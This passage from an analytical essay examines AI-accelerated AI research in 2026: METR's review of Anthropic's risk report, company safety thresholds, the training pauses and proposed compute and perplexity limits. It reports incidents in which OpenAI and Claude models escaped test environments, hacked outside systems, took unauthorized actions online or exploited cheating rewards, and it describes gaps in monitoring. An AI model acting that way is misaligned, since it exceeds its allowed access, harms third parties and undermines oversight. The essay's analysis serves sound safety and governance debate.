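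METR also depended on Anthropic's goodwill. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between making models more capable and making them safe, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR acknowledged that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticised the redactions. But the terms were better than those for the review in May, when Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing.

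### A threshold at two

The size of the speed-up matters to Anthropic because its policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which triggers further duties. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the two conditions for meeting it. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that the automation of research caused the speed-up, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs.

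Anthropic's August report, which covered February to July, came close to this line. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026) notes that the company still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence, because its best tests no longer ruled much out. In the public version, the company described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

METR read a private version with less firm wording, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private figures, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

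The public sentence accurately stated the central estimate. But a reader would have thought the threshold was some way off, when the gap was a fraction of the measurement error. The reader could also have learned that the company itself thought it might have crossed the threshold.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe but had plausibly already crossed the early-warning threshold. The review appeared on the same day as the assessment. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to help hold it to its mission, could have asked for an outside review of the August report too, but had not done so when Mowshowitz went through the text in *Anthropic Risk Report*. In early November, Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the document a US company files before it sells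 shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic had already met it.

The published figures do not settle this. The range of 1.1 to 2.9 includes two, and METR compared the past year with the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy uses the fastest sustained pace before AI helped much. If that pace was faster than the average, the policy's ratio is lower than METR's. Tadepalli's argument also bears on the second condition, because extra compute for experiments is one of the "other inputs". But Anthropic only has to *expect* a doubling, and Cotra's reading is natural if one trusts METR's central estimate. Nobody can measure the quantity behind the threshold to within 50%, so whoever applies the threshold has to rely heavily on judgement.

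### Cotra's extrapolation

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by more than that. Progress comes from more training compute and better algorithms. Suppose each normally contributes one unit a year. If total progress doubles to four units and compute still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three, which is three times their usual rate. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about how large the speed-up is and how much of it AI caused.

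Better algorithms require both labour and compute for experiments. She assumes that the two matter equally and that experiments get no extra compute, so the rate of improvement is proportional to the square root of labour. AI then has to multiply labour by four to nine to make improvement two to three times as fast. The faster pace also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she raises the multiplier to about ten by now. She compares this to a researcher who lives through ten days for every day that passes outside, which is worth more than having ten colleagues.

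She notes that this is close to the 12 in the Slack polls, but the match is weak support. METR has good reasons to distrust such answers, and Kwa's models for the second quarter of 2026 show only that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output. Stronger AI since then may have raised the gain. Cotra's argument would also require a smaller gain if compute grew. If Anthropic also tripled the compute for experiments, AI would only have to triple the labour to make algorithms improve three times as fast, before allowing for new ideas becoming harder to find.

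According to Cotra, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. An example with invented numbers shows how much this depends on whether and how quickly it compounds. An "old-year" here is the amount of progress that used to take a year. If the pace is now twice the old one and doubles again after every old-year of progress, the next old-year takes six months and each one after it takes half as long as the last, as in Solomonoff's scenario. The whole infinite series then takes a year. If each doubling needs two old-years of progress instead, the series takes two years. If the pace stays at twice the old one, each year brings two old-years and the series never ends.

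METR's data contain at most one doubling of the pace, so they are compatible with all three. Besides the doubling itself, the extrapolation requires that AI be the main cause, that each gain in ability keep producing a big enough gain in labour, and that no bottleneck in compute, data or ideas appear. Davidson accepts the evidence that AI will automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but considers it only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating, which he thinks "could go either way". He adds that full automation would make progress two to three times as fast even without further acceleration, and that people can't handle that pace either.

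### Sixteen weeks late

METR's review of Anthropic's August report covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July and came out on 5 November, 113 days later. Anthropic took the first 30 days to publish its report, and METR's review took the other 83.

At twice the old pace, 113 days bring as much progress as about seven and a half months used to. The figure is just under five months if the true speed-up is a factor of 1.3, and about eleven months if it is a factor of 3. According to dprkay, the trend on METR's graph is about 29 AECI points a year, so Anthropic's best models would have gained about nine points during the 113 days the public waited. If those points are comparable to Epoch's, Cunningham and colleagues would expect the same gain from making the software four times as efficient.

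Anthropic could have acted on what it knew without waiting for METR. The delay matters for everyone who relies on an outside check, including governments and other companies, because under the timing condition they can respond only in the time left after the check is finished. In the growth example with r equal to 2, the company had 4.5 months left after the fourth doubling. A government that waited 113 days for an independent review would have had about three weeks to agree on a response and carry it out.

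Most of this delay is avoidable. METR finished its work at Anthropic on 29 October and published its assessment seven days later, so the public learned about the pace in October almost at once. The slow part was the cycle in which a company writes a long report about models it already has and an evaluator then reviews it. An evaluator with permanent access could publish a short estimate every month, though it would still need the company's permission, and the company would still know the pace before the public did.

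## Company thresholds and the training pauses of 2026

Leading developers learn of any acceleration first, but this makes a runaway less likely only if they then slow down (assumption 3). By 2025, twelve had published policies in which they promised to take certain steps once their models reached a given level of ability, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all cover AI that speeds up AI research, but they require the companies to report or add safeguards far more often than to stop.

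### Anthropic's threshold

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July has a threshold for automated research that the company can cross in two ways. One is to have models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, defined as within a factor of five.

The other is the doubling of the pace of progress, plausibly because of AI, that METR thinks Anthropic may have reached by July. Under the full text, the pace has to be twice what Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, and twice the fastest it ever sustained without such help, over at least three generations of models. The trend also has to look likely to bring even more acceleration if it continues.

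Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally grow threefold a year, for a combined ninefold gain. At twice that rate, a year would bring two ninefold gains, or 81-fold. The company warns that doubling its researchers' productivity would speed up progress by less than this.

The last condition, about further acceleration, reflects a change Anthropic made in July. Suppose ideas have become so hard to find that progress without AI would run at a third of its old rate, and AI triples it. AI then accounts for two-thirds of all progress, but the overall pace is unchanged, so the company has not crossed the threshold. Anthropic reasons that such a trend might well continue at a steady pace. This reasoning is sensible if the aim is to catch a runaway early, but the company would by then depend on AI for most of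 its progress, and a sabotaging or deceptive AI could do a lot of damage without any acceleration. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Anthropic's warning to investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold is too specific to be boilerplate, even though companies tend to list every conceivable risk in such filings so that investors can't sue over the ones they leave out. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the filing devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks, including the risk that Anthropic's models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place.

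### What Anthropic has to do next

Crossing the threshold does not by itself oblige Anthropic to slow down. The company plans to respond with ambitious security projects, complete logs of its important AI development work, systematic tests of its models' alignment, and stronger attacks on its own safeguards. It must also get an outside review of its risk report if the public version omits too much for readers to judge the conclusions. It will ask the reviewer to comment within 30 days.

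Anthropic recommends much stricter standards for the industry as a whole, but does not promise to meet them unilaterally. Under these standards, a developer at this level should be able to argue strongly that its models have not acquired dangerous goals, and that not even its chief executive could use them to cause a catastrophe. The developer should also allow for the possibility that its own AI has tampered with the evidence.

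It does promise to delay development in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a model above the threshold, it will wait until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will wait until its own safety measures are at least as good as theirs.

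In the case between these, a careless rival is close behind. Anthropic then has no duty to delay, though it writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too. People who worry about a race worry most about this case, and it may well be the actual one. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), observes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Even if Anthropic had a clear lead, its duty to delay would end once it lost that lead.

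The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member who oversees the policy, make the final decision on whether the risk assessment is adequate and what to develop or deploy as a result. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The board and the Trust have to approve the report only if a major part of the case for going ahead is that other companies' AI would create much of the risk anyway.

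The same two people propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Between February and July 2026 Anthropic issued five new versions, and at least two of them changed the definition of this threshold. The company publishes every version with a list of changes. But a threshold that changes as the company approaches it is a weak commitment, even if each change is an honest attempt to make it clearer.

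The February version made the biggest change. It dropped Anthropic's pledge to stop training a model that reached a certain threshold unless the company could be sure that the model would be safe. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, a board member wrote that the company no longer wanted to be "tying [ourselves] to the mast", and an executive said that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic argues in the new policy that if only careful developers stop, careless ones will set the pace and the careful ones will no longer be able to do useful safety research.

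This is a serious argument, and people who want everyone to slow down often make it themselves. But a pledge is meant to bind a company when it later wants to break it. A company that drops its pledge because competition is strong has shown that the pledge does not hold under strong competition.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework states the duty to stop more clearly but sets a higher threshold for it. The April 2025 version has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level if it helps as much as a very good mid-career engineer assisting each OpenAI researcher would have in 2024, and OpenAI must then protect it better against theft. It reaches the "Critical" level if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets OpenAI produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024 and sustain that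 pace for several months. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified the safeguards such a model needs.

Three months of progress at five times the 2024 rate equals fifteen months at the 2024 rate. If OpenAI relied on the speed test alone, most of a runaway could happen before the company had to stop. The test for a superhuman researcher might give an earlier warning, but in the shadow evaluations, judging an AI's research took a lot of work even when the research was poor. METR's estimate for Anthropic is about twice the earlier pace. That acceleration might cross Anthropic's threshold, which does not require a stop, but fall far short of OpenAI's fivefold threshold, which does.

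A group of OpenAI's safety staff makes recommendations, the company's leaders decide, and the board can overrule them. OpenAI also allows itself to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In August 2026, it announced it would revise the framework to suit more capable models.

Google DeepMind's policy, the *Frontier Safety Framework*, includes "critical capability levels" for machine-learning research. In the September 2025 version, one level applies when AI has substantially accelerated AI progress compared with historical rates, and another when AI could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost. The framework doesn't put a number on "substantially", so the company has a lot of room to decide when the first level applies.

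DeepMind must write a safety case before it releases a model that has reached a critical level, arguing that it has reduced severe risks to an acceptable level. A company governance body must approve the safety case, according to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*. Google DeepMind (2025) extended this procedure to large-scale internal use of models that reach the research levels. In principle, the extension could restrain self-improvement before a release if the governance body sometimes refuses approval.

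DeepMind updated the framework in April 2026, adding lower "tracked" levels in some areas to spot risks earlier. The newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes this but finds the new governance section thin, with little accountability to anyone outside the company. All three companies' policies largely share this weakness. Anthropic does the most to let outsiders review its reasoning, but none of the three policies gives an outsider the power to stop a training run.

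### The pauses of summer 2026

None of these research-speed thresholds triggered the pauses that followed. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes the company's response. OpenAI immediately stopped its most advanced models from doing work in its research clusters that involved running code or using tools with internet access. It soon reopened a more limited and secure way to run code, then checked each type of work separately before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

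OpenAI was also cautious because it had decided on 7 August that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking ability. On 18 August, much of the work on Astra was still on hold until OpenAI could move it to better-isolated systems, starting with safety research. The company was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run while it used smaller runs to test whether the safeguards worked and the models behaved as intended. By November, it had released Astra models to the public.

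The newsletter *OpenAI paces the frontier* points out that OpenAI had held back releases before, including GPT-4 for seven months, but had never before announced limits on further training. OpenAI had also suspended internal use of a model earlier in the summer. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures*, reported on 21 July that the model could work for long periods on open-ended tasks and had helped disprove a famous conjecture in geometry. Its persistence also gave it more chances to do things users had not asked for. OpenAI's prior tests had missed this behaviour, and the company discovered it only by monitoring the model in use. OpenAI then restored limited access.

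One of OpenAI's new safeguards makes pausing the default when the monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary. The system pages the safety, security and research teams, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This is much like Yudkowsky's counter, which stopped the program unless a programmer approved. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the work it monitors.

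But the system monitors for break-ins, data theft and attempts to defeat safeguards. An AI that made research ten times as fast without doing any of these things would not trigger an alarm. OpenAI has built a fast throttle, but catching a runaway would require connecting it to a measure of research speed.

Anthropic's pauses began when OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. An outside tester's environment had been connected to the internet by mistake. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions online in another test, in which it had been given internet access deliberately.

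Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, reports that the company stopped outside tests of unreleased models' hacking ability and briefly stopped its own. For several weeks it paused the riskier reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise. It resumed most of this work after adding a system to detect escape attempts. It moved its own riskiest tests to better-isolated systems and required outside testers to agree to stricter rules. At the end of August, some high-risk environments were still awaiting human review or an improved detector.

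Anthropic resumed work before it fully understood what had gone wrong. It suspected that the models had convinced themselves that the real internet was a simulation, and that they were too willing to cause harm to complete a narrow task. It had not yet established to what extent the models knew they were on the real internet. Better containment is a reasonable ground for resuming work when the known danger is an escape, but a weaker one if the models' goals are at fault, because more training could make them both more capable and more reckless.

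The incidents also exposed gaps in monitoring at both companies. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and left some of its models' tool use unmonitored. Anthropic had mostly checked a sample of test records after the tests were run, and it found its own incidents only because a competitor had publicly reported one. Both companies could stop work when they knew of a problem, but neither could be confident that it would detect one.

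An earlier pause at Anthropic fits the throttle argument better, because the company noticed that one part of its development was moving faster than its checks and halted that part without waiting for a disaster. By spring 2026 it was creating training environments faster than it could check them, and some of them rewarded models for cheating. In April it froze all changes to these environments for about a month. It found problems in more than 10% of the environments and allowed those back only after repairs. The freeze did not prevent the summer's incidents, though Anthropic suspects they would have been worse without it.

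Gizmodo's *Anthropic Says It Hit the Brakes on AI Testing Following Autonomous Hacks* is harsher on the companies, accusing them of paying lip service to a slowdown while they continue to train and deploy new models. They are still training and deploying new models, but companies that are only paying lip service don't usually stop work on a flagship model, and OpenAI wrote that the new security requirements had caused great cost and delays to its research.

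### Anthropic's delay in November

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay from September, argues for slowing down because AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer and safety work needed time to catch up. In the sequel on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The company wanted to improve the model's alignment and its protection against theft, and Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision.

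Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from teams that make its models more capable to safety projects, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. One morning's share price is weak evidence, but it counts against the idea that investors will punish any company that slows down.

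The delay is the best evidence so far that a developer will slow down without an emergency. It is only partial evidence, because Anthropic presented it as a higher standard it had chosen, not as a requirement of its research threshold. The company could also continue other research in the meantime. If its staff and models find better training methods by January, the new model will benefit, and Anthropic will have lost less than six weeks.

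At the same time, Anthropic adopted a 14-day waiting period that begins after it trains a model more capable than any before it. During that period, the company will not use the model in research to make later models more capable. Amodei called this an experiment and a small first step, and proposed a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days for all leading developers.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) compares the company to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who needs to stop but only slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that a self-improving AI would need six more generations to become extremely dangerous. Fourteen days for each generation adds up to twelve weeks.

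A fixed 14-day wait matters more as the loop gets faster. It adds only about 8% to a generation that takes six months, but it doubles the length of one that takes two weeks. If every generation had to include the full wait, there could be no more than 26 generations a year. But the previous model can continue the research during the wait, so the real delay may be smaller. Like the three-month wait in the growth models, the 14-day wait also doesn't limit how much each generation improves.

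Lifland (2026) wrote *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects AI to automate AI research soon. He called Dario's essay a step in the right direction, but he thinks it would take many years of slowdown to make the risks very small, because nobody is just a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligent AI. On that view, a delay of weeks is useful mainly as practice and as a signal to others.

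### Models that stay inside the company

Six days before Amodei's essay, Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), based on more than two dozen sources at or close to the two companies. Mills wrote that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. These models were far more powerful than the public ones, and the companies had struggled to contain or control them in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training more powerful models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

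OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold models back. The sources were anonymous, and worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter, so the report can't show what share of the staff agrees with them. Still, many people with direct knowledge described the same problem at two competing companies, and neither company denied it.

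Anthropic is right that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, at least when it comes to recursive self-improvement. Withholding a model protects the public from people who would misuse it, but the company can still use each model to help build a better one, many times over, without releasing any of them.

Withholding a model could even speed up the loop. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, of which 50,000 serve customers and 10,000 run automated research. Serving a new model to those customers would take all 50,000, but the company keeps it internal and leaves them with one that needs only 40,000. It can then use the spare 10,000 chips to double its automated research. In the long run the company might earn less and buy fewer chips, but a runaway could be over before that mattered.

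Secrecy also makes acceleration harder for outsiders to notice. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this by requiring the company to publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than earlier models. But the 30 days begin only when the company makes that decision, and this requirement does not oblige it to stop using the model.

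A throttle on self-improvement has to limit what a company does with its models internally, so a halt to public releases does not qualify. The 14-day wait is an internal limit, though a weak one, and so was OpenAI's suspension of its long-running model in July.

### How much the pauses prove

Two close rivals stopped valuable work in the same summer, though no law required it. Their pauses count against the view that competition makes it impossible for a leading developer to stop anything. Both companies could stop quickly because they control their own chips and people still take part in every research cycle. Their staff now have practice in stopping work, deciding what has to change, and restarting it in stages.

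It is harder to know whether the companies would also pause in response to acceleration alone. A break-in is an embarrassing event with a clear date and victim, whereas measurements of acceleration are disputed, and acceleration looks like success to the people deciding whether to pause. The incidents also made pausing easier than usual, because both companies had to fix similar problems at about the same time, so neither lost much ground to the other. A company that slowed down because its own research was going unusually well could not count on its competitor slowing down too.

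Concern about speed has influenced both companies. OpenAI gave rapid progress in its research as one reason for urgency in August, and Amodei gave it as a reason to slow down in September. But no measurement of speed obliged either company to stop, and each decided for itself when to start again.

The pauses were also too short to offset much of the acceleration. METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before is for October, after the company had resumed most of the work it paused in the summer. If Anthropic stopped all progress for six weeks every year and otherwise continued at twice the old pace, its average over the year would still be about 1.8 times the old pace. To bring the average back to the old pace, the company would have to stop for 26 weeks a year, or longer if the pace between pauses kept rising.

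## Proposals for limits that bind every leading developer

A single developer can start a runaway. If the most careful company stops and a rival continues, the rival reaches the same abilities a little later and can start the runaway that the careful company avoided (assumption 4). A pause by one company therefore delays a possible runaway by about the length of that company's lead.

If only closed developers pause, developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, may soon catch up. Suppose the best open-weight model is three months behind the best closed models, and every leading closed developer stops for a year while the open-weight developer continues at the same pace. It would catch up in three months, and by the end of the year it would be nine months past the point where the others stopped. Anthropic's six-week delay would use up about half of a three-month lead.

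Comparisons of public models understate the leaders' advantage, because companies keep their strongest models private. The Chinese outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), reported that an unreleased Anthropic model reached 186.3 on the company's capability index in November, against 179.4 for Fable 5.2, its best public model. At the recent pace of about 29 points a year, that difference adds almost three months to the lead. A follower might also slow down once it had no leader to learn from. A runaway requires chips as well as a good model. In the growth equation with λ equal to 1, a developer with a tenth as many chips for automated research improves its software a tenth as fast. But even a six-month lead is shorter than the time most governments need to pass a law.

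Many people inside the companies want an approach that covers every developer. On 28 July 2026, employees of all the leading American developers published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Pacing is the new term for deliberately slowing the most advanced AI development, above all automated research. The signers asked the government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools for a slowdown, but did not ask for the slowdown itself. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports 1,134 signers, while Fist and Khan, of the think tank Institute for Progress, report more than 1,300. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the same day that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

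The letter sets no limit, so a company can easily support it and continue at full speed. The letter is still useful because nobody can design tamper-proof chips or train inspectors in the middle of an emergency, so that work has to start before there is agreement on whether to slow down. People disagree much more about what the tools should be.

### Caps on computing power

Computing power is the obvious thing to limit, because AI chips are physical objects that few companies can make. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Aguirre (2025) proposed hard caps on the total compute used to train a neural network and on how fast an AI system may run. To show why speed matters, he imagines a chief executive whose entire staff works a hundred times faster than the executive. The staff do a hundred days' work in each of the executive's days, so most decisions are old by the time the executive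 hears of them.

Much of the checking would happen inside the chips. Each chip would hold a secret key for signing messages. A "governor", Aguirre's word for whoever runs the system, could locate the chip by timing its signed replies. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within a millisecond is at most 150 kilometres away. The governor could also limit the size of a cluster by restricting which chips can connect to each other, or license each chip for a fixed amount of computing at a time. When the licence runs out, the chip stops until it gets a new one. Like Yudkowsky's counter, this throttle works even if nobody is monitoring the chip.

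Enforcement would start with a handful of companies. ASML alone makes the machines that etch advanced AI chips, TSMC makes the vast majority of the chips, and NVIDIA, AMD, Google and a few others build the hardware that uses them. Aguirre thinks that at least the United States and China would each have to decide for its own reasons not to build superintelligence, and then agree on limits and inspections. The plan would fail if either decided otherwise. It could also fail if a government, with plenty of time to try, found a way around the locks on chips it already owned.

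The cap on running speed also has a loophole. If one system may do the work of at most 1,000 researchers, a company could run ten of them. The rule would have to count systems that share their results as a single system, and inspectors would have to be able to detect the sharing.

Aguirre admits a more basic problem, which is that a compute cap protects less as algorithms improve. He cites a study of image recognition in which the compute needed for a given performance fell by a factor of 2.5 every year. Suppose that, with today's methods, AI becomes dangerous at a training run of 10²⁸ FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform), and governments cap training runs at 10²⁷. If algorithms become 2.5 times as efficient each year, this tenfold margin is gone in two and a half years. At threefold a year, a common estimate for language models, it lasts just over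 two years, and at tenfold it lasts one. To keep the margin at even the slowest of these rates, governments would have to lower the cap to about 10²⁵ within five years.

Hardware of the same performance also gets about 30% cheaper each year, by Aguirre's figures. If both trends continued, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $1.7 million in five years, which thousands of organisations could afford. Aguirre accepts that a cap would then not be useful for very long, and that governments might have to regulate abilities or risks directly.

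A cap might erode a little more slowly than this. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new algorithms help large training runs more than small ones. In his hypothetical example, a new design makes training four times as efficient at 10²⁵ FLOP but only 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰. Researchers who test ideas on ever larger runs will therefore measure bigger gains than a developer under a cap would get. But Davidson guesses that companies measure their progress every few months, over which their runs hardly grow, so he expects this effect to inflate their figures only slightly.

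By one standard, the erosion is already far along. On 4 December, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). California and New York use the same threshold to define frontier models in their AI safety laws. A worldwide cap at that level would have allowed most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models. The largest may be exceptions, since a commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that McCandlish's statement is compatible with Mythos and Fable having used more.

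Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended a legal threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for large developers. McCandlish expects the threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because he thinks Anthropic trains models more efficiently. A threshold only determines which models the rules cover, so setting it low does far less damage than setting a cap low. But if efficiency triples every year, lowering a threshold tenfold compensates for only about two years of progress.

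Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, makes a stronger claim. As 机器之心 summarised it, a developer that put no limit on the speed of its research might be able to stay at the frontier without any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP. Compute would still matter enormously, but mainly for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning. A cap on single runs therefore leaves the software loop running, as in the growth models. It would be better to cap total research compute, though inspectors would then have to know what every chip is doing as well as how many there are.

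### A slowdown between the United States and China

The scenario *AI 2040* includes a "Plan A", under which the United States and China slow down together without having to trust each other. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), one of the plan's main ideas is to make progress in algorithms public. Neither country would then have a secret method that could put it far ahead if the agreement collapsed. Inspectors would limit the risk of publication by watching every cluster large enough to use the algorithms.

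The inspectors therefore have to find every cluster that matters. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A developer needs about 32,000 of these chips to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. At a kilowatt each, they draw 32 megawatts, as much as a small town, and such a large order of chips leaves invoices that inspectors can trace. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs only 3,200 chips and 3.2 megawatts, which would fit in an ordinary industrial building. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, then about two years from now the small cluster will be able to do what the large one does today.

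backslashN read Anthropic's announcement as "really bad news" for plans of this kind. On this reading of Plan A, the two countries have to move fast enough to finish before unmonitored clusters become dangerous, and backslashN wonders whether that day has already come. It probably has not for the most capable models. Anthropic's figure also leaves out everything the company spent on finding its methods, which a secret project would normally have to spend as well. Under Plan A, however, the secret project could read about the methods and pay only for the final run. Publishing algorithms and monitoring only large clusters go badly together when algorithms are what makes small clusters sufficient. The two governments could keep the most efficient methods secret instead, but each would then have to worry about what the other had found.

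### Perplexity as a speed limit

Developers could limit how good a model becomes instead of what goes into it. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that modern AI gets its intelligence mainly from being trained to predict large amounts of data. He wants to measure progress by perplexity, a quantity that reflects how well a model predicts data.

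A language model gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Suppose a test text has four tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4 just before processing each one. The product of these probabilities is 1/256. Perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4, so the model's predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice between four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave each token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. Researchers usually use its natural logarithm, called log-perplexity or pretraining loss, which is 1.39 for the weaker model and 0.69 for the better one.

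OpenAI tested its models on some of its own code that they had not seen in training. Log-perplexity was 0.904 for GPT-4o, 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for a model that OpenAI had not released by November. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. This sevenfold acceleration could be partly an artefact. The test set is small, and Toby Ord suspects that recent models do better because their training concentrated more on code.

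*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central passage of the proposal. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a limit and not cross it until they reach a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One example is a replacement for today's monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. A second limit with its own milestone would follow, and so on. At the recent rate, OpenAI would get from 0.732 to 0.70 in two and a half months and to 0.68 in four, so a limit at 0.70 would have to be in force by early 2027.

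On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed the idea. They added the principles that the limits on how far AI may exceed people can loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and that a developer has to show its safeguards are good enough before passing each limit. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control over the future. But as Constantin points out, they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

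Perplexity has advantages over the tests in use now. A developer can measure it before reinforcement learning, the stage when a model may begin to learn dangerous habits. It also keeps changing after models have passed nearly all the questions on a benchmark. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a reply published on 4 December, Kaplan (2026) calls perplexity an excellent research tool and gives Anthropic's own figures, but argues that perplexity has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

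Perplexity does not measure anything a model learns after pretraining. The table compares OpenAI's log-perplexity figures with scores on AECI, Anthropic's capability index, as 机器之心 reported them.

| Model | Log-perplexity (lower is better) | AECI score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A log-perplexity limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 was much more capable. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also reports that GPT-5.2 had nearly the same log-perplexity as GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. Judged by this number alone, OpenAI would have appeared to make hardly any progress during a period in which it invented reasoning models.

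The next drawback is that a developer can raise a model's perplexity without making the product worse. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. The model could be brilliant, but it gives any word containing a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite. A smaller change also works. If the developer of the better model in the four-token example, which has a perplexity of 2, makes it give one of the four tokens a probability of one in a million, its perplexity rises to about 53, though it predicts the other three tokens as well as before.

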